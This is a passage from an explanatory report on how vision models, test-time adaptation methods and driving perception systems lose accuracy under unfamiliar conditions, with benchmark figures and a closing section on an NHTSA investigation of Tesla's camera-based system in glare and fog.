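By 2025, many web-trained models did well on ImageNet-C, the corruption benchmark from Hendrycks and Dietterich. In *LAION-C*, Li, Klein and colleagues (2025) point out that such corruptions are common in web images, so they built a benchmark with six artificial distortions that should be rare there. One rebuilds a photograph as a mosaic of smaller pictures, another breaks it into bent vertical lines, and a third changes the brightness in a checkerboard pattern.

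To check that the distortions were unusual, the researchers compared the distributions of CLIP's image vectors. The distance from LAION was about 70 for LAION-C and 40 for ImageNet-C, where a larger distance means less similar images. Across the 58 vision models they then tested, average accuracy stayed near or above 60% on ImageNet-C and was much lower on LAION-C. Accuracy also varied more on LAION-C among nine models pretrained on the same web collection, with a standard deviation of about 27 points, compared with an average of about 10 on other OOD benchmarks.

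The low average does not by itself show that models generalise badly, because Li and colleagues made the strongest distortions severe enough that either people or a standard vision transformer could only guess. They therefore also tested 19 people, who viewed each picture for 2.5 seconds and sorted it into one of 16 categories. The best models matched or outperformed the best people. This is evidence that some models can recognise objects under distortions they have rarely or never encountered, but the evidence does not extend to unfamiliar kinds of image.

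*OODBench* (Lin, Bai and colleagues, 2026) tested whether vision-language models, which answer questions about pictures, could tell if an everyday photograph or street scene contained a particular kind of object. Guessing would give 50% accuracy. Before the test, CLIP and a similar model, BLIP-2, scored how well each object's name matched the image. An image-object pair counted as "simple OOD" if one of these two models scored it poorly, and "hard OOD" if both did.

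| Model | Ordinary pairs | Simple OOD | Hard OOD |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 92.0% | 73.4% | 65.1% |
| Gemini | 91.1% | 71.8% | 63.5% |
| LLaVA-NeXT | 84.8% | 64.5% | 63.2% |
| Qwen2.5-VL | 90.4% | 64.7% | 68.7% |

The drops are large, but they are hard to interpret because of how the pairs were selected. The ordinary pairs exclude everything that was difficult for CLIP or BLIP-2, which widens the gap. The OOD pairs include objects that are marginal to a scene, which may be hard to notice even if they are familiar. When Lin and colleagues replaced CLIP and BLIP-2 with other scoring models, accuracy on everyday photographs changed by at most about two points. This shows that the difficulty is not specific to CLIP and BLIP-2, but it does not show that unfamiliarity causes it.

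Asking the models to reason step by step gave mixed results. Gemini improved from 63.5% to 73.5% on the hard pairs, but GPT-4o fell from 92.0% to 78.1% on the ordinary ones. Newer systems have replaced the models in the table, so the scores do not measure the current state of the art.

In *On the Out-of-Distribution Generalization of Large Multimodal Models*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025) tested such models on synthetic images, natural changes of condition, and medical and molecular images. The models struggled outside common training domains. The researchers considered whether the models misunderstood the classes, failed to extract the visual features, or failed to connect the two, and identified the last as the main problem. Adding worked examples to the question improved accuracy significantly, but this remedy was vulnerable to differences between the examples and the test images in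 domain, label proportions or spurious correlations.

Self-supervised models such as Meta's DINOv3, released in 2025, learn from very large image collections without captions. The Flickr experiment by Fang and colleagues suggests that such models can be robust without language if their images are diverse enough, but that a larger model will not necessarily perform well in conditions missing from its training data.

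### Which older benchmarks are still useful?

For a web-trained model, ImageNet-C still measures how much noise or blur reduces accuracy, but it no longer tests whether the model can handle an unfamiliar corruption. ImageNet-Sketch, ImageNet-R, PACS and DomainNet have the same problem with artistic styles, because the styles they use are common on the web. These four benchmarks can still test generalisation to unfamiliar styles if the training data exclude those styles, as LAION-Natural was designed to do. The test sets also need cleaning, because Mayilvahanan and colleagues found in 2024 that at least 5% of the images in ImageNet-R and several parts of DomainNet belonged to the opposite style (natural instead of stylised, or the reverse).

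ImageNet-A consists of photographs chosen because one ResNet-50 misclassified them, so it tests difficult images rather than one known change. ImageNetV2 helps check whether a model's score depends on the original test images, since people are about equally accurate on both test sets.

Of the ImageNet variants, ObjectNet seems most likely to test models on images unlike those in web training data. It varies viewpoint, rotation and background, and the available comparison found no sign that LAION covers it better than ImageNet does. However, that comparison used a LAION collection from 2021, and ObjectNet has been public since 2019. A developer testing a newer model would have to check the model's training data for ObjectNet images or photograph new objects.

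## Can a system in use notice that conditions have changed, or adapt to them?

Developers cannot train a model for every condition, so a deployed system needs a fallback. It can estimate from unlabelled images how accurate its model still is, and stop or hand over to a person if the estimate is too low. These estimates are often good for blur and noise but poor when the model relies on spurious features. The system can also adjust the model to the new images, which can raise accuracy at first but ruin the model over a long period of use.

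### Estimating accuracy without labels

A classifier gives each class a probability, and its confidence is the largest of these. If the probabilities are well calibrated, predictions with 80% confidence are right 80% of the time, so the average confidence over many images equals the accuracy.

A classifier calibrated on ordinary images may be miscalibrated under new conditions. The earlier cow-and-camel classifier follows the background. If it is calibrated on its training photographs, its confidence is 95% on every photograph. When the backgrounds are reversed, its confidence is still 95%, but its accuracy is 5%.

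Baek, Jiang and colleagues (2022), in *Agreement-on-the-Line*, estimate accuracy from how often different networks give the same answer. Finding the line that Miller and colleagues described, which predicts OOD accuracy from ordinary accuracy, takes labelled images from the new conditions. Baek and colleagues discovered that the agreement between pairs of networks usually lies on almost the same line, and measuring agreement takes no labels. The method has three steps:

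1. Measure how often each pair of networks agrees on ordinary images and on new ones. Suppose one pair agrees on 84.1% of the ordinary images and 69.1% of the new ones, and another pair on 97.7% and 90.3%.
2. Rescale these shares with Φ⁻¹, as Miller and colleagues did, and fit a line. The points become (1.0, 0.5) and (2.0, 1.3), so the slope is 0.8 and the intercept −0.3.
3. Apply the line to a network's accuracy on labelled ordinary images. An accuracy of 93.3% becomes 1.5 after rescaling, the line gives 0.8 × 1.5 − 0.3 = 0.9, and the predicted OOD accuracy is 81.6%.

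A refined version also uses each network's agreement with the others on the new images. The table compares its estimates with those from average confidence, giving the mean error in percentage points.

| New conditions | Average confidence | Agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Small photographs with simulated fog | 4.5 | 1.5 |
| Small photographs with simulated snow | 5.9 | 1.3 |
| Satellite images from later years | 2.9 | 1.3 |
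| Camera traps at new sites | 4.5 | 5.0 |
| Tissue images from a new hospital | 13.3 | 5.5 |

In the last two rows, neither accuracy nor agreement lies close to a line. A developer can detect this without labels by checking how well a line fits the agreement figures. The method can use copies saved during a single training run instead of many separately trained networks, and such copies gave mean errors of 2.2 and 3.6 points on two datasets. But nobody has fully explained why agreement follows accuracy so closely, and Baek and colleagues found that the two lines match only for neural networks.

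Estimating accuracy from agreement between networks also fails if they all rely on the same spurious feature. Two classifiers that rely on the background agree on every photograph, whether the cows stand on grass or sand, so the method would predict no loss of accuracy.

### Where the estimates fail

Yu and colleagues compared ten such predictors in ODP-Bench, using 1,444 trained models and 29 OOD datasets, two of them text. For each dataset, they calculated the rank correlation between the predicted and true order of the models, and counted a predictor as effective if the correlation exceeded 0.7. The table shows three of the better predictors. "Confidence" is the share of new images on which the model's confidence exceeds a threshold that the developer sets using ordinary labelled images, and "stability" measures how often a model's answer stays the same when the image is slightly altered.

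| Dataset | Main change | Confidence | Stability | Agreement | Effective predictors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10-C | Artificial corruptions | 0.95 | 0.82 | 0.99 | 9 of 10 |
| ObjectNet | Viewpoint and setting | 0.79 | 0.88 | 0.97 | 5 of 10 |
| iWildCam | Camera site | 0.67 | 0.54 | 0.51 | 0 of 10 |
| Terra Incognita | Camera site | 0.37 | 0.36 | 0.42 | 0 of 10 |
| Waterbirds | Background | 0.22 | −0.19 | 0.47 | 1 of 10 |
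| CelebA | Sex and hair colour | 0.39 | 0.03 | 0.16 | 0 of 10 |

For Waterbirds and CelebA, the test images came only from the group on which models usually do worst. In CelebA, this group is blond men. Models often classify them as "not blond" with high confidence because most blond people in the training images are women. One predictor had a correlation of −0.96 on Waterbirds, so a developer who trusted it would tend to choose the worst models. The predictors worked much better when Yu and colleagues tested them on single classes of PACS, which have no such strong spurious link.

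The benchmark measures whether a predictor can rank models on the same images. A monitor in a car has a harder task, because it must decide whether one model is accurate enough in the current rain. Even a perfect ranking would not show whether the best model is right 90% or 60% of the time.

No method of estimating accuracy without labels can be reliable for every kind of change. In the earlier example of alternating points on a line, any such method would give the same estimate for both possible labellings, although the two true accuracies sum to 100%.

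### Flagging single unfamiliar images

Accuracy estimates need a batch of images from the new conditions, but a car may have to react to a single one. OOD detection gives each image x a familiarity score S(x) and flags the image if the score is below a threshold. Common scores use:

- the network's output, such as its confidence;
- the distance from the image's representation to those of the training images;
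- statistics of the responses in several layers, as in a detector called GRAM.

If a developer sets the threshold to accept 95% of ordinary images, a camera that processes ten images per second produces a false alarm every two seconds on average. A practical system would therefore have to combine the scores of several images, which delays the warning.

In *One Model, Many Behaviors*, Krumpl, Avenhaus and Possegger (2026) tested whether a network's training method affects the detection of unfamiliar images. They applied 21 detectors to 56 ResNet-50 networks, all trained on ImageNet but in different ways. They measured performance by AUROC, the probability that a random familiar image gets a higher familiarity score than a random unfamiliar one, so guessing gives 50%. No detector was best for every network. The combination of detector and training method explained 21% of the variation in scores,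 far more than either did alone. Several leading detectors worked best with the original ResNet-50 training, which researchers had probably used when developing them.

Average detection of unfamiliar images improved with classification accuracy up to about 76%, the level of the original ResNet-50. Beyond that, more elaborate training raised accuracy, but detection tended to get slightly worse. Confidence was also poor at distinguishing unfamiliar images from difficult familiar ones. Its AUROC was 90.7% when the network had classified the familiar images correctly, but only 67.7% when it had misclassified them. The GRAM method had an AUROC of 89.7% in both cases.

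*A Systematic Analysis of Out-of-Distribution Detection Under Representation and Training Paradigm Shifts* (Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier, 2025) found that the best type of detector also depends on the architecture and on how much the images differ from the training set. For a convolutional network, scores based on the raw outputs did best on fairly similar images, and scores based on the geometry of the representation became more competitive as the images became less similar. For a transformer, the best scores often measured how much of an image's vector lies outside the directions common in training.

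They also tried to choose detectors for a new network using only its representation of the training images. This worked between two closely related convolutional networks, but on fine-tuned transformers and 47 ImageNet models it did about as well as choosing the same number of detectors at random, so developers still have to test detectors on the network they will use. Both studies mostly used images of unfamiliar things, so their rankings may not hold for a familiar street in fog.

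### Invariance can hide the change

If a representation f is invariant to fog, any familiarity score S computed from it satisfies S(f(Tx)) = S(f(x)), where x is an image and T adds the fog. A monitor that uses only f therefore cannot detect the fog. This does no harm while the network still recognises every pedestrian. But if thicker fog hides a pedestrian and the network maps the image to the same vector as an image of a clear, empty road, the monitor cannot detect the error.

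The monitor can avoid this problem by using information that the final classifier ignores, which could come from the pixels, an early layer or another sensor. A single representation can also serve both purposes if fog always adds the same vector to it, as a change of colour did in the additive representations described earlier. The monitor can then measure the representation along that vector's direction, which the classifier ignores. Tesla's degradation detection and the image-quality checks in face recognition are also meant to detect poor viewing conditions. A fog detector alone would still give needless warnings whenever the network works well in fog, so a developer also has to find out how much fog causes errors.

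Some experimental evidence supports a trade-off between generalisation and detection. Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier cite work by Harun and colleagues on neural collapse, in which the vectors of each class cluster around a single point late in training. In that work, stronger collapse improved OOD detection but worsened OOD generalisation. The mechanism differs from the one in the fog example, because a network can ignore differences among its training images of a class and still respond strongly to something new.

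### Adapting to the new images

The simplest form of adaptation changes only the network's normalisation layers. For each channel, meaning the responses of one filter, such a layer computes

x′ = γ(x − μ)/σ + β,

where μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the responses, and γ and β are learned weights. Normally, μ and σ come from the training images. Suppose they are 10 and 4 for a filter that responds to edges, and a pedestrian's outline produces a response of 14. The normalised value (x − μ)/σ is then 1. If fog halves every response, the outline produces 7 and the normalised value drops to −0.75. Recomputing the statistics on foggy images gives a mean of 5 and a standard deviation of 2, which restores the value to 1.

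Wang, Shelhamer and colleagues (2020), in *Tent*, add a second change. Their method, TENT, reduces the entropy of the predictions,

H = −Σ p_c ln p_c,

where p_c is the probability of class c. Entropy is low when the network is confident: probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4 give 0.67, while 0.9 and 0.1 give 0.33. TENT processes each batch as follows:

1. It computes μ and σ from the new batch in every normalisation layer.
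2. The network predicts the labels, and TENT calculates the entropy of the predictions.
3. TENT changes γ and β slightly in the direction that lowers the entropy. These make up less than 1% of the network's weights, and the others stay fixed.
4. The next batch passes through the changed network.

TENT relies on the observation that confident predictions are more often correct. On small photographs with the most severe corruptions, new normalisation statistics alone reduced the error rate from 40.8% to 17.3%, and TENT reduced it to 14.3%. On ImageNet-C, the error rate was 49.9% with new statistics and 44.0% with TENT.

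But lower entropy doesn't always mean fewer errors. If a network gives a pedestrian a 60% probability of being a post, TENT may raise this to 90%. In one test, a network trained on handwritten digits was used to read house numbers, and TENT increased its error rate from 71.3% to 79.8%. A network that gives every image the same label with complete certainty has zero entropy, so minimising entropy does not rule out this useless solution.

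### Collapse over long or unbalanced streams

Continual adaptation keeps updating the network as conditions change, without resetting it for each new condition. Press, Schneider and colleagues (2023), in *RDumb*, tested this on streams of 7.5 million images in which one corruption gradually gives way to another, such as fog turning to rain. They count a model as collapsed if it becomes less accurate than the same model without adaptation. The table gives ResNet-50's average accuracy over each stream.

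| Method | Short stream | Long stream, easy | Long stream, medium |
|---|---|---|---|
| No adaptation | 18.0% | 34.1% | 17.3% |
| New normalisation statistics only | 31.5% | 42.6% | 27.9% |
| TENT | 15.6% | 3.9% | 1.4% |
| CoTTA | 34.0% | 14.9% | 7.7% |
| EATA | 41.8% | 48.2% | 35.4% |
| Reset every 1,000 batches | 46.5% | 49.3% | 38.9% |

To guard against collapse, CoTTA restores a random 0.1% of the weights to their original values after each batch, and EATA penalises large departures from the original weights. CoTTA did well on the short stream but collapsed on the long ones, which had ten times as many images. The best method, RDumb, returned the whole network to its original weights every 1,000 batches. *When and Where to Reset Matters for Long-Term Test-Time Adaptation* (2026) argues that existing resets often come at the wrong time and discard useful knowledge, and proposes resetting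 only part of the network, and only when needed.

The results from 2023 are now old, but newer work has found the same problem. Sójka, Masana and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking the Teacher-Student Framework for Test-Time Adaptation*, studied methods such as CoTTA that keep two copies of the network. The student learns from the teacher's predictions, and the teacher's weights are a slow average of the student's:

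θ_teacher ← 0.999·θ_teacher + 0.001·θ_student.

The teacher's weights are a running average of the student's, which is meant to keep the teacher stable. But the original weights' direct share of that average is 0.999ⁿ after n batches, or 37% after 1,000 and less than 1% after 5,000. The student's errors enter the teacher, which then gives the student worse labels. In a version of CoTTA without its other safeguards, student accuracy was 27.3% on one pass through a sequence of ImageNet-C corruptions and 7.9% over 20 passes, compared with 18.0% for the original network. When the teacher's weights were fixed, student accuracy was 28.8% on one pass and 31.3% over 20.

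Sójka and colleagues then tested four complete methods on five long benchmarks with two batch sizes. The original versions scored at least one point below the unadapted network in 21 of the 40 cases, while the versions with a frozen teacher did so in three. But freezing the teacher can also prevent useful adaptation. With batches of 64 images, it lowered CoTTA's accuracy on the repeated ImageNet-C sequence from 52.8% to 35.4%.

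An unbalanced stream can cause errors even without a long history. Suppose a filter responds to trucks, and a car spends several minutes behind a convoy of them. Almost every image produces a high response, so the recomputed mean is high, and subtracting it removes much of the evidence for a truck. Sójka and colleagues found that accuracy fell as they sorted the images more strongly by class, even with a frozen teacher. Small batches also make the statistics unreliable. On DomainNet images, recomputing the statistics from batches of ten reduced accuracy from 54.7% to 49.6%, while batches of 64 left it almost unchanged.

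### Why a self-adjusting system is hard to validate

A safety test before release applies to one set of weights. If a car's model adapts after release, its weights depend on the images it has processed and their order, so two cars that shipped with identical software can later react differently to the same pedestrian. Testers cannot try every possible sequence of images, and passing a short test is weak evidence of how a model will behave after adapting for longer, as CoTTA's results show.

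A method that is stable on one network may also not be stable on another. EATA doubled ResNet-50's accuracy on the medium stream but lowered a vision transformer's from 42.0% to 38.5%. Results also depend on the settings. Making the learning rate ten times larger reduced CoTTA's accuracy on a long stream of small photographs from 56.0% to 10.3%, about chance for ten classes. A developer without labels from the new conditions has no direct way to choose these settings.

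Adaptation can raise a network's average accuracy while introducing new errors. Sójka and colleagues counted the images that the original network classified correctly and the adapted one did not. With CoTTA, this number rose steadily on long streams, even where the adapted network's accuracy was well above the original's. A car with an adapted network might therefore handle fog better but miss a pedestrian whom the tested version would have detected.

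Adaptation can also make a monitor unreliable. TENT directly increases a model's confidence, so average confidence may rise while accuracy collapses. The survey *Beyond Model Adaptation at Test Time* (2024) describes an alternative called AETTA, which estimates an adapting model's accuracy from how much its predictions disagree when parts of the network are randomly switched off. But a network that has started giving the same answer for every input may show almost no disagreement, so this measure alone isn't a sufficient safeguard.

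Resets make validation easier because only the images since the last reset can affect the weights, though with RDumb's settings that is still up to 64,000 images. Recomputing normalisation statistics for each batch, without changing any weights, means that only the current batch can influence how the network adapts. A more cautious developer can keep the network fixed while it is in use, collect images that the monitor flags, and retrain and test a new version before releasing it. The car then cannot adapt when it first encounters new conditions, so it still needs a safe response to the monitor's warnings.

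## How much accuracy does driving perception lose in new weather, cities and countries?

A driving perception system turns sensor data into a description of the road that the car's planning software can use. Cameras record colour images, and lidar measures distances by timing reflected laser pulses, producing a cloud of 3D points. Networks use these data to label every pixel with a class such as road or person (semantic segmentation), draw a 3D box around each vehicle and pedestrian, or map the surroundings as seen from above (a bird's-eye view). In 2021, a segmentation network trained on clear daytime images lost more than half its score in bad weather. Newer networks lose much less, largely because of better pretraining, but they still do worst at night.

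### Fog, night, rain and snow

Cityscapes, a standard dataset of street scenes, has 2,975 labelled training images, all taken by day in clear weather. *ACDC* (Sakaridis, Dai and Van Gool, 2021) provides 4,006 images labelled with the same 19 classes and divided almost equally among fog, night, rain and snow. Its images come from Swiss roads, and no location appears in both the training and test sets. Where fog or darkness hid something, annotators consulted the original video and a photograph of the same place on a clear day, so the labels cover some pixels that nobody could identify from the foggy or dark image alone.

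HRNet, a convolutional network trained on Cityscapes, scored 80.4% mIoU on Cityscapes but 35.3% on ACDC, with 44.8% in rain, 38.4% in fog, 35.1% in snow and 20.6% at night. The same network trained on ACDC reached 75.0% on the same test images, so the missing training data account for about 40 of the 45 points lost. The two datasets differ in cameras and roads as well as weather. Training on both gave 81.2% on Cityscapes and 74.8% on ACDC, so learning to handle bad weather did not make the network worse in good weather.

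Sakaridis and colleagues also trained a separate copy of another network, DeepLabv3+, on each condition's 400 training images and tested every copy in all four conditions. The table gives mIoU in percent.

| Test images | Trained on clear days (Cityscapes) | Trained on fog | Trained on night | Trained on rain | Trained on snow |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fog | 45.7 | 68.7 | 58.5 | 65.2 | 59.2 |
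| Night | 25.0 | 40.7 | 59.2 | 46.0 | 38.0 |
| Rain | 50.0 | 63.5 | 55.6 | 73.5 | 69.3 |
| Snow | 42.0 | 59.1 | 49.6 | 63.5 | 70.5 |

Training on images from any one bad condition helped in the other three, although part of this gain may come from the camera and the Swiss roads, which all four sets share. The network trained on night images did better in fog, rain and snow than the networks trained on those conditions did at night.

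Domain-adaptation methods of the time gained little from unlabelled images of bad weather. Six of the eight tested scored below the same network without adaptation (38.0%). The best reached 45.7%, less than a network trained on just 100 labelled ACDC images (47.1%).

Adaptation has since improved a great deal. A leading method from 2023 scored 70.4%, and Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *ICM*, reached 75.7% with unlabelled ACDC images. Their method finds parts of an image where the network has low confidence in a background class, such as snowy pavement, and pastes in pixels of the same class from a high-confidence part. It then penalises the network if its prediction changes. This technique added only 1.3 to 2.0 points, so most of the improvement since 2023 probably came from switching to the pretrained network DINOv3.

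Some models now do as well without any images of bad weather. *Stronger, Fewer, & Superior* (Wei, Chen and colleagues, 2023) reports 77.6% on ACDC for Rein, a small module inserted between the frozen layers of a pretrained network and trained on Cityscapes. That is higher than both the result of Li and colleagues, who claim the best score only among adaptation methods, and the 75.0% that HRNet reached after training on ACDC. A modern network trained on ACDC would probably score higher still, so this doesn't mean that the loss has disappeared.

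The current size of the accuracy loss is uncertain because published figures conflict. Bai, Zhuge and colleagues (2026), in *Spectral Invariant Fusion and Refinement for Domain Generalized Semantic Segmentation*, list Rein at 55.9% at night, while Wei and colleagues report 70.6% for it. For a newer model trained on Cityscapes, Bai, Zhuge and colleagues report 83.7% in fog, 75.3% in snow, 74.2% in rain and 57.9% at night. Night has the lowest score in both papers.

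### From German to American roads

In *Train in Germany, Test in The USA*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2020) trained PointRCNN, which detects cars from lidar points alone, on KITTI, a dataset recorded around Karlsruhe in clear daytime weather. They then tested it on Waymo's dataset from Phoenix, Mountain View and San Francisco. A detection counted as correct only if the predicted 3D box and the true one had an intersection over union above 0.7. For fully visible cars within 30 metres, average precision was 11.9%, compared with 85.3% for a PointRCNN trained on Waymo's data.

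The main problem was the size of the boxes. In the United States, the best-selling vehicle was a pickup truck about 5 metres long, while Germany's was a compact car about 4 metres long. If a box has the right centre but is 12% too small in every dimension, its overlap with the true box is 0.88³, or about 0.68, and it counts as a miss. If the boxes are compared only from above, height is ignored and the overlap is 0.88², or about 0.77, which is enough to count as a match. This helps to explain why the KITTI detector scored 45.2% on Waymo from above but only 11.9% in 3D. Replacing the sizes of its 3D boxes with the true ones raised the 3D score to 77.1%.

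Wang and colleagues propose a correction that requires only the average car size in the new country, which a developer could get from vehicle registrations or sales data:

1. Subtract the average height, width and length of cars in the training data from the averages in the new country.
2. Add these differences to every labelled box in the training data, and stretch or shrink the lidar points inside to fit.
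3. Fine-tune the detector on the altered scenes.

The table gives the average precision of the KITTI detector on three other datasets, again for fully visible cars within 30 metres.

| Test data | Unchanged | Size correction | Fine-tuned on 10 labelled scenes | Trained on that dataset |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Argoverse | 27.7% | 48.2% | 49.2% | 57.8% |
| nuScenes | 13.3% | 23.9% | 21.7% | 38.1% |
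| Waymo | 11.9% | 53.3% | 70.9% | 85.3% |

The correction recovered between 43% and 68% of the loss. A simpler version, which adds the difference in size to the detector's output, often overcorrected because the predicted boxes had already shifted slightly towards the new sizes. This simpler version reduced the score of a Waymo-trained detector on KITTI from 13.1% to 3.9%.

Unlike most of the losses described so far, this one is partly due to concept shift. Lidar measures only the near side of a car, so the detector has to estimate the hidden length from its training data. The same points from a rear bumper may belong to a short car in Germany and a long one in the United States, so a representation that ignored the country would not remove the loss.

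Sensors also affected the results. The nuScenes dataset comes from a lidar with 32 beams and records about a tenth as many points per car as Waymo. When the researchers compared boxes from above, a detector trained on nuScenes scored 73.4% on nuScenes, 78.8% on Waymo and 89.0% on Lyft, another American dataset. Better sensors in the new domain outweighed the change of place. The differences between rows in the table therefore reflect sensors, weather and scenery as well as car size.

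The detectors from 2020 are out of date, but newer camera-based models have been tested on similar shifts. Bai and colleagues trained a model on Cityscapes and tested it on two other sets of street images, BDD100K, which comes from the United States, and Mapillary, whose images vary widely in size and capture conditions. The model scored 67.6% on BDD100K and 78.5% on Mapillary. The best older method that used a ResNet averaged 56.4% across the two.

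These scores do not measure how much accuracy a model loses from the move itself, because the comparison includes no model trained on the target dataset. About 13% of BDD100K's labelled images show fog, night, rain or snow, so weather changes along with place. Sakaridis and colleagues also warn of severe labelling errors in those images, which would lower even a perfect model's score.

### From video games to real streets

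Researchers often test simulated training data by training models on GTA5, a set of 24,966 images from a video game, and testing them on photographs from Cityscapes. *Domain Generalization for Semantic Segmentation* (Schwonberg and Gottschalk, 2025) compares more than 40 methods. The table shows how the scores have risen.

| Method | Year | Network | Cityscapes, mIoU |
|---|---|---|---|
| IBN-Net | 2018 | ResNet-101 | 37.7% |
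| TLDR | 2023 | ResNet-101 | 47.6% |
| DIDEX | 2024 | MiT-B5, a transformer | 62.0% |
| Rein | 2024 | DINOv2 | 66.4% |
| SoRA | 2025 | DINOv2 | 71.8% |

With ResNet-101, the best average over three sets of real photographs rose by only 0.9 points between early 2023 and the survey. Larger gains came from new architectures and pretraining. Progress on Cityscapes may now be slowing again, since the model Bai and colleagues published in October 2026 scored 71.3%, slightly below SoRA.

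To measure how much the pretrained networks contributed, Wei and colleagues froze each one, trained only a decoder on the game images, and averaged the scores on Cityscapes, BDD100K and Mapillary. Frozen DINOv2 reached 61.1%, compared with 47.1% for the best of six specialised methods. Those methods include domain randomisation and other ways to make features less dependent on style. Adding three specialised augmentations to frozen DINOv2 changed the average by between −1.1 and +0.2 points. Rein, which adds about 3 million trainable weights to a network of 304 million, raised the average to 64.3%.

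The 14-point advantage of frozen DINOv2 partly reflects its newer and larger network, not just its pretraining. But size alone does not explain the advantage, because MAE, a network of similar size that learned by filling in hidden parts of images, averaged only 43.0% when frozen. Bai and colleagues found a similar pattern when they trained models on Cityscapes and tested them on other real streets. Without its specialised parts, their model averaged 70.9%, which was 14.5 points above the best ResNet method. Those parts added another 2.2 points.

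Fine-tuning the whole network on game images raised MAE's average from 43.0% to 54.2% and DINOv2's from 61.1% to 61.7%, but lowered CLIP's from 52.4% to 51.1%. Rein did better than full fine-tuning with all five networks tested, which suggests that small changes preserve more of what the networks usefully learned in pretraining.

Schwonberg and Gottschalk object to methods that use real photographs to vary the style of game images, because using real photographs avoids the problem that domain generalisation is meant to solve. The objection also applies to DINOv2 and CLIP, which learned from real photographs before they processed any game images. These models' scores show that a developer may need few labelled street photographs, but not that a network can learn from a game what real streets look like.

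More varied synthetic data can also help. Rein's score on Cityscapes rose from 66.4% to 68.1% with a second synthetic dataset, Synthia, and to 78.4% with a third, UrbanSyn. Adding a sixteenth of the Cityscapes training set, about 186 photographs, raised it to 82.5%. For comparison, a single linear layer trained on Cityscapes on top of a frozen network scored 81.1% in *DINOv3* (2025).

The choice of synthetic data also matters. In the survey, the best methods averaged 68.3% on real photographs after training on GTA5 but only about 55% after training on Synthia. The averages cover slightly different classes, and Synthia is smaller. Schwonberg and Gottschalk suggest that Synthia's different camera viewpoints and lower rendering quality also contribute to the gap. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of camera position. Doing so would require rendering the same streets from several heights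 and angles.

### Faults in bird's-eye-view models

A bird's-eye-view model combines images from cameras around the car into one map, so a fault in one camera can leave a gap. In *RoboBEV*, Xie, Kong and colleagues (2023) tested such models with eight simulated problems. Six change the images: brightness, darkness, fog, snow, motion blur and a reduced range of colours. The other two imitate a camera that stops working and one that loses frames.

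Pretraining and long sequences of past images both improved robustness in these tests. A model with a memory of earlier frames can keep a pedestrian on the map when a camera briefly fails, but it cannot add one who first appears during the failure. Models that do not estimate depth explicitly also tended to be more robust. If a model first estimates the distance to each pixel, an error caused by fog puts the object in the wrong place on the map.

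*Benchmarking and Improving Bird's Eye View Perception Robustness in Autonomous Driving* (2024) extends these tests to models that combine cameras with other sensors, and proposes using a pretrained CLIP network to improve robustness. The paper acknowledges that its corruptions cannot cover every real situation and that it mainly compares broad design choices. Models that handle depth differently usually differ in other ways too, so the tests do not prove which difference makes some models more robust.

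Combining sensors helps most when they fail at different times. Darkness affects a camera much more than a lidar, which supplies its own light. If each sensor missed 10% of pedestrians independently, the two together would miss only 1%. But thick fog can impair both at once, so their errors are not independent. A network trained only with all its sensors working may also learn to rely on one of them and do badly when that sensor fails, even though the other still provides useful information. A developer therefore has to train and test the combined model with each sensor missing.

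### Pedestrians whom detectors may miss

*Bias Behind the Wheel* (2023) compares how well detectors find pedestrians of different genders, ages and skin tones, and examines whether the differences change with brightness, contrast and weather. It tests four general object detectors and four designed for pedestrians. Most of the eight use older networks such as ResNet-50 and VGG16, so their error rates do not apply to current vehicles.

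A higher miss rate for children could arise because children are rare in the training images, which a developer could correct by collecting more images of them, or because they are smaller. At the same distance, a 1.1-metre child is only 63% as tall in pixels as a 1.75-metre adult. A test could separate these causes by comparing children and adults of equal pixel height under the same light. Any remaining gap would point to the training data or to differences in appearance and movement. Comparisons between skin tones need the same kind of check, because the groups photographed at night may also differ in distance and clothing.

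ACDC shows how conditions affect accuracy on people as a class, though it has no labels for age or skin tone. Copies of DeepLabv3+ that were each trained and tested in the same condition scored 78.2% IoU for pedestrians in snow, 70.8% in rain, 67.4% at night and 53.5% in fog. Unfamiliar weather therefore cannot explain the difference. Sakaridis and colleagues attribute the low score in fog to reduced contrast and the small size of distant people.

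Riders of bicycles and motorcycles are harder to label than pedestrians. In the 2026 results from Li and colleagues, the model scored 77.2% on pedestrians and 60.4% on riders. These scores measure how well the model labels pixels, so they do not mean that it failed to detect 40% of riders.

### Why per-frame scores do not measure safety

A model can get a good segmentation score while missing many people. Suppose a test set contains five nearby pedestrians who cover 20,000 pixels each and ten distant ones who cover 200 each. A model that labels all the nearby pedestrians perfectly and misses all the distant ones has an IoU of 100,000/102,000, or 98%, although it missed two-thirds of the people. A strict detection score can instead understate how well a model performs. The KITTI detector received no credit for many American cars that it had found, although a vehicle using the detector might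 still have braked for them.

The timing of missed detections also matters. Two detectors that each miss a pedestrian in 10 of 100 frames have the same per-frame score. If the misses are scattered, software that tracks objects from frame to frame can fill the gaps. If all ten occur in a row, at ten frames per second, the pedestrian goes undetected for a second, during which a car at 50 km/h travels about 14 metres.

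A planner can slow down when visibility is poor, but only if the network signals that its labels are unreliable. Sakaridis and colleagues therefore also scored networks on their confidence, rewarding low confidence where annotators could not identify a pixel from the image alone. DeepLabv3+ scored 67.8% with its own confidence values, lower than the 70.0% it scored when every prediction was treated as certain. Marking exactly the unreadable areas as uncertain would have raised the score to 73.3%. The potential gain was largest at night, from 59.2% to 67.1%.

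Schwonberg and Gottschalk recommend extending research on domain generalisation to complete driving systems. The benchmarks in this section do not test tracking, planning or braking, which also affect whether a missed pedestrian leads to a collision.

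## What do vehicles on public roads show?

A crash on a public road, unlike a benchmark result, depends on the whole driving system, including the driver. A US investigation of Tesla provides the clearest public evidence that ordinary poor visibility can cause a deployed system to fail. It documents individual failures in glare, fog and dust, but not how often they occur.

### Tesla's cameras in glare, fog and dust

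Tesla sells a driver-assistance system called Full Self-Driving (Supervised), or FSD, which steers, accelerates and brakes while the driver watches the road at all times, as the system requires. In mid-2021 Tesla began moving from cameras and radar to cameras alone. It also introduced degradation detection, software meant to recognise when visibility is too poor for the cameras and to warn the driver.

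The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US vehicle safety regulator, opened an investigation on 17 October 2024. Tesla had reported four crashes in sun glare, fog or airborne dust (Fortune, 2024). In one, a 2021 Model Y struck and killed a pedestrian. *Feds Question Using Tesla FSD in Fog or Sun Glare* reports that the other three cars were Model 3s.

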